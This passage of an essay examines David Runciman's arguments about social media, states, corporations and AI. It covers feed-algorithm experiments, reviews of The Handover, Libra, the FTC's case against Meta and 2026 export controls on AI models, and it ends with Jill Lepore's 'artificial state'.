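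### Experiments on social media feeds

If networks change people's politics by showing them more of the same, then changing what they see should change their politics too. Researchers have tested this by altering the feeds of randomly chosen users.

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment run with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 American election. The researchers sampled more than 20,000 users on each platform and, for three months, showed some of them the newest posts first instead of the algorithm's selection. Those users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. In the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes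 us overblown?*, Andy Guess discussed this result and two related experiments, in which showing people fewer reshared posts, or less content from like-minded sources, also made no difference to their attitudes.

Newer experiments have found small effects. A 2025 study by Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder users' feeds on X for ten days. Moving down posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democracy reduced polarization by 2.1 points on a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate their warmth towards each party from 0 to 100.

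Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger and much longer test around the 2024 election. They assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives for up to six months. Some alternatives promoted posts likely to appeal to both parties, and another added news from reliable sources. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 points. Polarization in the United States had been rising by about 0.6 points a year for four decades, so this undid roughly two and a half years of the increase. The effect on the researchers' full index of polarization was only 0.027 standard deviations. That result was barely statistically significant, and polarization was one of ten main outcomes, so it is weak evidence on its own. They found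 no effect on news knowledge or support for partisan violence.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, may explain why the Meta experiment found no effect. In the summer of 2023 they assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm moved to the right on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations, and were, for instance, 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable. Switching from the algorithm to the chronological feed had no effect on these views. Neither switch affected how people felt about the two parties.

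The likely reason is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and people who already had the algorithm kept following those accounts after it was switched off. If so, switching an algorithm off, as the Meta researchers did, would not reveal the effect it had already had. But the estimate of the effect of switching it on is based on about 1,200 people who had been using the chronological feed. They had chosen that feed over the default, so they may react differently from other users.

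These results partly support Runciman's view of networks. The content a network shows people can affect their opinions and their feelings about the other party, but much less than the phrase "echo chamber" suggests. The results also weaken his contrast between mindlessness and manipulation, because an owner could deliberately produce a shift that an algorithm produces by accident.

The experiments can't show whether networks have replaced parties as a source of belonging, since nearly everyone in them stays on the network. Experiments that pay people to leave offer better evidence, and Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which leaving Facebook reduced polarization. Feed experiments test delegation only in the choice of what to read, so they provide no evidence about governments that leave decisions to machines. Here 76% of the X users had begun on the default feed, and it could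 still influence them after they stopped using it, which is how Runciman expects small surrenders to work.

The evidence on online crowds is indirect. Stray and colleagues reduced polarization by 0.042 standard deviations with a feed that promoted constructive posts and pushed down insults and outrage, but they didn't measure what a mob does to its victim or to a nervous politician. The experiments don't test surveillance at all. To study it, researchers would have to compare what governments do with the data, across countries or over time.

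Comparing randomly assigned groups also cannot reveal an effect that reaches everybody. If Facebook has changed how politicians campaign or what newspapers print, that change affects both people with the altered feed and people with the normal one. Stray and colleagues expect that changing the feed for all users would have a larger effect than they measured, partly because politicians and journalists would start writing for the new algorithm.

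## From Facebook to AI in The Handover, and the record since 2018

Runciman was applying his argument about machines to AI before *How Democracy Ends* came out. In 2017 he gave a talk, *States, corporations, thinking machines* (Runciman, 2017), at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. His interests, according to the abstract, included how robots differ from corporations and markets, and what happens to democracy when people delegate decisions to machines. His main example in the book, published the following year, was Facebook.

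In January 2020 Runciman made the argument in more general terms to the technology writer Azeem Azhar, in the Exponential View podcast episode *Superintelligence Already Rules the World*. He said that artificial decision-making machines, called corporations and states, had existed for hundreds of years and had greatly sped up the development of societies. He and Azhar also discussed why the people who build AI should take account of politics. Exponential View recommended a review of *How Democracy Ends* as further reading.

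### The first handover

In *The Handover*, Runciman (2023) turns this into a history of the modern world. He argues that people have spent several centuries building states and corporations, which are artificial versions of themselves with superhuman powers, and have come to rely on them for decisions that no individual could carry out. AI is now joining them, and only states and corporations had the power to build it. Runciman calls the transformation they brought about, with its explosive economic growth and doubling of life expectancy, the First Singularity, borrowing the futurists' word for a coming moment when machines change what it is to be human. If AI brings a second singularity, it will do so in a world that the earlier machines, states and corporations, still dominate.

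The Roman Empire and the Catholic Church were powerful artificial bodies long before modern states and companies existed, but Runciman doesn't count Rome as a robot. He thinks the modern ones are different because people can copy them. Denmark and South Korea have little in common except a form of state and economy that has made both rich. In 2018 he discussed copying mainly as a worry about shell companies. In The Handover he uses it to explain why the modern kind of organisation spread, since it can work with whatever people and places it is given.

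Runciman keeps Hobbes's automaton from the earlier book but reads it more carefully. He introduces the state as a kind of robot, then takes this back because people can touch a robot but not a Leviathan. He also rejects a suggestion by the historian of science George Dyson that Hobbes had imagined something like a neural network, an intelligence spread across many minds, because Hobbes never credited the state with intelligence and thought groups tended to be stupider than their members. Hobbes wanted a state that would work even with a fool in charge. Runciman settles on "artificial agent", and by this account the title of the 2020 podcast was wrong. A state can act in its own right and on a scale that no person can match, but it is "no smarter than the rest of us".

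The correction makes the comparison with AI more useful. A state has great power to act but no special ability to think, while an algorithm may be very good at solving problems but needs somebody or something to act on the answer. Each can supply what the other lacks, and Runciman ends his introduction by worrying about an alliance between them that people can't control.

Runciman also keeps the comparison between companies and AI in *The Handover*, but refines it. According to the New Yorker's review, excerpted on Slashdot as *Maybe We Already Have Runaway Machines*, he compares the state to a general AI, which serves many functions, and a corporation to a narrow AI, which has limited autonomy to pursue particular purposes.

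### The state as a danger

In *How Democracy Ends*, Runciman hoped the state could tame Facebook. In *The Handover*, he describes the state as one of the machines that might destroy everybody. He writes of states and corporations, "They have the power to kill us all," though he still credits them with reducing poverty and disease.

The 2018 book kept catastrophe and technological takeover in separate chapters, but by November 2023 Runciman was treating them as one problem. In *Lewis-Runciman transcript*, he and the journalist Helen Lewis discussed the four dangers that researchers on existential risk mostly study: AI, climate change, nuclear war, and engineered or accidental disease. Runciman said states and corporations control all four. He argued that if killer robots ever come for people, it will be because people have lost control of their political and economic machines.

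His main example was nuclear war. The mad leader people imagine starting one could do so only because a large bureaucracy has arranged for the button to work. Deterrence is a game of chicken, in which each side tries to persuade the other that it won't swerve. A machine has no qualms, so a state can make its threat more believable by removing human beings from the process. Runciman told Lewis that China and the United States were already in an arms race on this premise, and might play the game over Taiwan. States do have this incentive to automate their threats, but they also have a reason not to, because a software error could destroy them. A year later Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that human beings should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

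Runciman also changes his view of abdication. In 2018 he feared that citizens were about to give their power away. In *The Handover* he argues that they did so centuries ago, and that on the whole it made them safer and richer. This is a difficulty for the earlier book, because if people could hand decisions to one artificial agent and still go on to build democracies, they might be able to do it again.

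Runciman offers a partial answer. States and corporations have never entirely escaped their dependence on the people who make them up, and thinking machines may allow them to. A government that relies on soldiers, clerks and tax collectors has to worry that they will refuse an order, but it has less reason to worry if it can automate their work. Even Runciman's minimal definition of democracy depends on the people with guns choosing not to use them.

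Runciman concludes that people have to decide which artificial agents to side with. He argues that they can't simply choose the human over the artificial, because states and companies have shaped them for too long.

### Founders and boards

Runciman's view of Zuckerberg also changed greatly. In 2018 he called Zuckerberg a bigger threat to American democracy than Trump. By 2023 he thought people pay too much attention to founders because they are more comfortable when they can trace a decision to a person.

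OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November 2023. Runciman discussed the dismissal with Lewis within days and said it was "a bit like him being fired by Chat GPT". OpenAI had begun as a non-profit, and its six-member board had no duty to maximise profits. As Runciman told it, three members had ties to effective altruism, a movement that includes many people worried about AI, and they needed only one more vote for a majority. Altman could be the cleverest man in the world and still be outvoted. Runciman concluded that an organisation's internal structure matters as much as the algorithm in its machines or the brains of its staff.

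But Altman was back within five days. Nearly all the staff had threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board. The formal structure had let the directors dismiss him but not keep him out. Runciman could reasonably reply that employees and investors are part of a company's structure too, but that would make his claim harder to test, because almost any result would fit it.

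His better example is Jeff Bezos, since selling books by post was about a century old when Bezos started Amazon. Bezos's genius was for building a company. Runciman also told Lewis a story that suggests the opposite. Peter Thiel, an early investor in Facebook, advised Zuckerberg to sell it for a billion dollars, and Zuckerberg overruled him, though another founder might have sold.

At Facebook, now called Meta, the founder is hard to separate from the structure because Zuckerberg's shares let him overrule everybody. Under a different arrangement, he could have been dismissed as easily as Altman, whose dismissal lasted only a few days. Lewis raised Elon Musk as a similar case. She thought people were usually wrong to picture a technology boss turning a dial that controls what everyone sees, but that Musk had been doing roughly that after buying Twitter. Runciman said technology companies tend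 to replace their rule-breaking founders with duller managers, as Apple replaced Steve Jobs with Tim Cook, but that Musk might be an exception.

Runciman's view of Trump had also changed. In 2018 he had relied on the machinery of the American state to contain Trump, but five years later he was worried about what Trump might do to it. He told Lewis that the state's great merit is that it is impersonal, so presidents come and go, and that Trump was dangerous because he was "hyperpersonalizing the impersonal machine".

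### Two reviews of The Handover

Bryan Appleyard, who had co-written a book on AI with the scientist James Lovelock, reviewed *The Handover* favourably in *Leviathan 2.0* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2023). He found it slightly rambling but informative, honest about the difficulty of the question and free of ideology. He particularly liked Runciman's suggestion that humans might go the way of the horse, which the internal combustion engine made useless within a few decades. He also highlighted a more hopeful passage about the eighteenth-century philosopher Condorcet. Hobbes's state only needs somebody to be in charge, but Condorcet thought many people judging together could reach better answers than one. Runciman suggests that a well-run democracy might therefore achieve "genuine collective artificial intelligence", which Hobbes's state can't.

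Oliver Eagleton (2023), an editor at New Left Review, was hostile to the book in *David Runciman's armchair politics*. He objected to the "we" in its subtitle, *How We Gave Control of Our Lives to Corporations, States and AIs*, and asked whether it included the millions of Indians who died as a result of British colonialism, or the Native Americans whom settlers massacred. In his view the state was never independent of everyone in society. It served a particular class, opening up markets for investors and securing cheap labour by force. "Not a handover, but a smash-and-grab," he wrote. He also doubted that modern states spread by copying, since feudalism covered much of the globe as well. He argued that understanding how Britain and Bolivia got their present states requires studying conquest and revolution.

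Runciman does acknowledge some of this history. His introduction lists colonial exploitation among the horrors that states and corporations can unleash, and his first chapter compares the treatment of migrant labourers in Qatar to the use of construction materials. But he describes these as what happens when states and companies "go wrong", while Eagleton thinks the machine was doing what its masters wanted. Runciman also writes that the human parts of Hobbes's state "join in willingly", which poorly describes how most people came under British rule.

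Eagleton also complains that Runciman never properly defines "artificial" and seems to use it for anything collective. This is only partly fair, because Runciman's first chapter explains what he means by an artificial agent, and a group that acts through offices and rules differs from a crowd. It is less clear why such a group should be called inhuman when people hold every office and wrote every rule.

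The more serious disagreement is about democracy. By Eagleton's account, Runciman presents a choice between giving AIs more political power, which would produce better answers with less accountability, and giving the public more say, which would produce worse answers with more accountability. Eagleton thinks this amounts to asking people to accept their distance from power for their own good. He agrees on very little with Lemieux, the free-market critic of the 2018 book, but both doubt that a powerful state acts for the public as a whole. If they are right, a government could bring the technology companies under control without benefiting its citizens.

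### Libra

Runciman told Lewis that the most powerful companies still lack an army and a currency, which states have kept for themselves. He said that when Zuckerberg tried to launch a currency called Libra, "the US Treasury killed it like that".

The dates don't support "like that", because Libra lasted more than two and a half years. Facebook announced it on 18 June 2019 as a digital currency that a Geneva-based association of companies would run. Opposition came quickly. A senior member of Congress asked Facebook to stop work the same day, the Treasury secretary voiced serious concerns within a month, and in September the French finance minister said he would not allow Libra in Europe. PayPal, Visa and Mastercard pulled out in October. But its backers redesigned the project in April 2020, renamed it Diem that December and moved it to the United States in 2021. They sold what was left in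 January 2022, saying that talks with federal regulators had made it clear they could not go ahead.

Runciman may be closer to the truth about who stopped Facebook's currency. David Marcus, who had led the project, said in 2024 that Janet Yellen, then Treasury secretary, had warned the head of the Federal Reserve in 2021 that approving it would be political suicide. Marcus admitted that he wasn't in the room. He also said the Fed's lawyer then told the banks involved that the Fed couldn't stop them from launching the currency but wasn't comfortable with it.

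Libra is good evidence that a state can still stop a technology company from taking over a basic state function, but weaker evidence of democratic control. Members of Congress questioned Zuckerberg in public, but Congress passed no law against Libra and no American regulator formally banned it. If Marcus is right, officials ended it in private conversations.

### The case against Meta

The antitrust case against Meta is a closer match for Standard Oil, the precedent Runciman relied on in 2018. In December 2020 the FTC sued Facebook, alleging that it had bought up rivals to protect a monopoly. It wanted the company to sell Instagram, bought in 2012, and WhatsApp, bought in 2014. The FTC had reviewed both purchases at the time and allowed them. The lawsuit began under Trump, continued under Biden and came to trial in April 2025, during Trump's second term.

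On 18 November 2025, Judge James Boasberg ruled against the FTC. He held that the agency had to prove Meta still had a monopoly, whether or not it had one in the past, and that the agency had failed to do so because TikTok and YouTube now competed with Meta for the same users. The FTC appealed in January 2026, so a breakup remained possible.

This case, which the government lost, took roughly as long as the one that Theodore Roosevelt's government and its successor won. The ruling supports Runciman's warning that money and power now move faster than democratic politics, since the market changed while the lawyers argued. But it also weakens his argument that people can't easily leave Facebook because their friends are there. Boasberg found that Americans spent only about 17% of their time on Facebook, and 7% of their time on Instagram, looking at their friends' posts. They spent most of the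 rest on videos and other material from strangers, which people can get elsewhere. Competition had weakened Facebook's hold without any help from the FTC, although many of the users had gone to another network whose workings they couldn't see.

The government's loss in court is also not a failure of democracy. A state that always won such cases would be more frightening. Congress wrote the competition laws, elected presidents of both parties pursued the case, and a judge heard the evidence in public and explained his decision.

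### Export controls on Anthropic

The most forceful action came in June 2026 and concerned AI. An executive order that month called for developers to voluntarily show the government their most advanced AI models up to 30 days before release, as Lawfare recounts in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The order stated that it was not intended to require licences. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare considers this a licensing system in practice.

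In less than a day, the government did to Anthropic's best products what it had failed to do to Instagram in five years. This shows that a state can overpower a leading technology company, which some readers may have doubted in 2018.

It is less clear that citizens controlled any of this. Voters had elected the president, and Congress had given the executive its main powers over exports in a 2018 law. But that law predates such models, and it exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review. The public also knows little about how the new system works. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration would not disclose details (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Runciman complained in 2018 that nobody could see what Zuckerberg was doing, and his complaint applies equally well to a government that decides in secret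 which AI models people may use.

In these three cases, the state was most successful when it had to explain itself least, and it failed, at least at first, when it had to persuade a judge in open court. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and governments often have good reasons to act quickly on security. But these cases give little support to the hope that democracy gives a state its strength against technology companies. They fit better with Runciman's later fear of a president who makes the impersonal machine personal.

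### Runciman since 2024, and Lepore's "artificial state"

Runciman has continued to discuss technology since he left Cambridge in 2024, though more as a historian of ideas than as a commentator on particular AI systems. In 2025 he was still arguing that digital technology rewards impulse at the expense of collective thought. In *Rethinking democracy*, a conversation with Mark Leonard published by the European Council on Foreign Relations, which Leonard directs, he argued that democracy is not disappearing, but the forces shaping the world, including technology, no longer fit the model that worked for the past fifty years. This is close to his position in 2018.

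In October 2026 Runciman's podcast, Past Present Future, ran a series on the history of transhumanism, the belief that technology can take people beyond their biological limits. He and his guest, Duncan Bell, discussed whether supercomputers would open new possibilities for people or make them obsolete, and why transhumanism had moved from the political left to the right. An episode on Silicon Valley was to follow.

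By then the American historian Jill Lepore had published *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026), a title that would suit a book by Runciman. Lepore knew his work. BookBrowse's *Book Summary and Reviews of The Handover by David Runciman* reprints her endorsement, which praises his history of "earlier takeovers by other artificial creatures of our own making". But when interviewed for Harvard FAS's *Jill Lepore on history, dangers of ‘the artificial state’*, she traced the new book to lectures she gave at Yale and to Hannah Arendt's *The Human Condition* (1958). Arendt thought that totalitarianism and automation both make human beings superfluous.

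The idea had also appeared in an article Lepore wrote for the New Yorker in 2024. According to the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *New Yorker Article Explores Civic Life in the Machine Age*, Lepore's article featured Lawrence Lessig. Farrell and colleagues had applied Lessig's idea that code is law to Facebook. Lepore therefore shared at least one source with the arguments surrounding Runciman's, but there is no sign that she took the concept from Runciman.

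Runciman and Lepore also mean different things by an artificial state. For Runciman, every modern state is artificial, and useful for that reason. Lepore's artificial state is the digital system through which governments and companies automate public debate, and it threatens to displace the liberal democratic state. In *The Ghost in the Machine*, a review of Lepore's book, Kavenna explains that Lepore objects to replacing democratic deliberation with "prediction by calculation", not to artificial things such as pianos and suspension bridges. In her endorsement of *The Handover*, Lepore called it a plea for "a new and fortified commitment to all that is human". This sounds more like Lepore than Runciman, who writes in his introduction that "To fixate on the human would be a mistake".

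Lepore is closer to the Runciman of 2018 on how democracies reach this point. She thinks citizens are complicit, and gives the example of someone who tweets about politics but doesn't go to the polling station and talk to the neighbours who run it. She told the journalist Chris Hedges, in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)* (Hedges, 2026), that government by machine came about largely by accident in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. But in this century she sees "a small number of men" who run huge corporations and would quite deliberately like to replace democratic states with their own rule. Runciman, by contrast, had called Zuckerberg a decent man who meant democracy no harm, and by 2023 he was telling people to look past the founders to the companies they had built.
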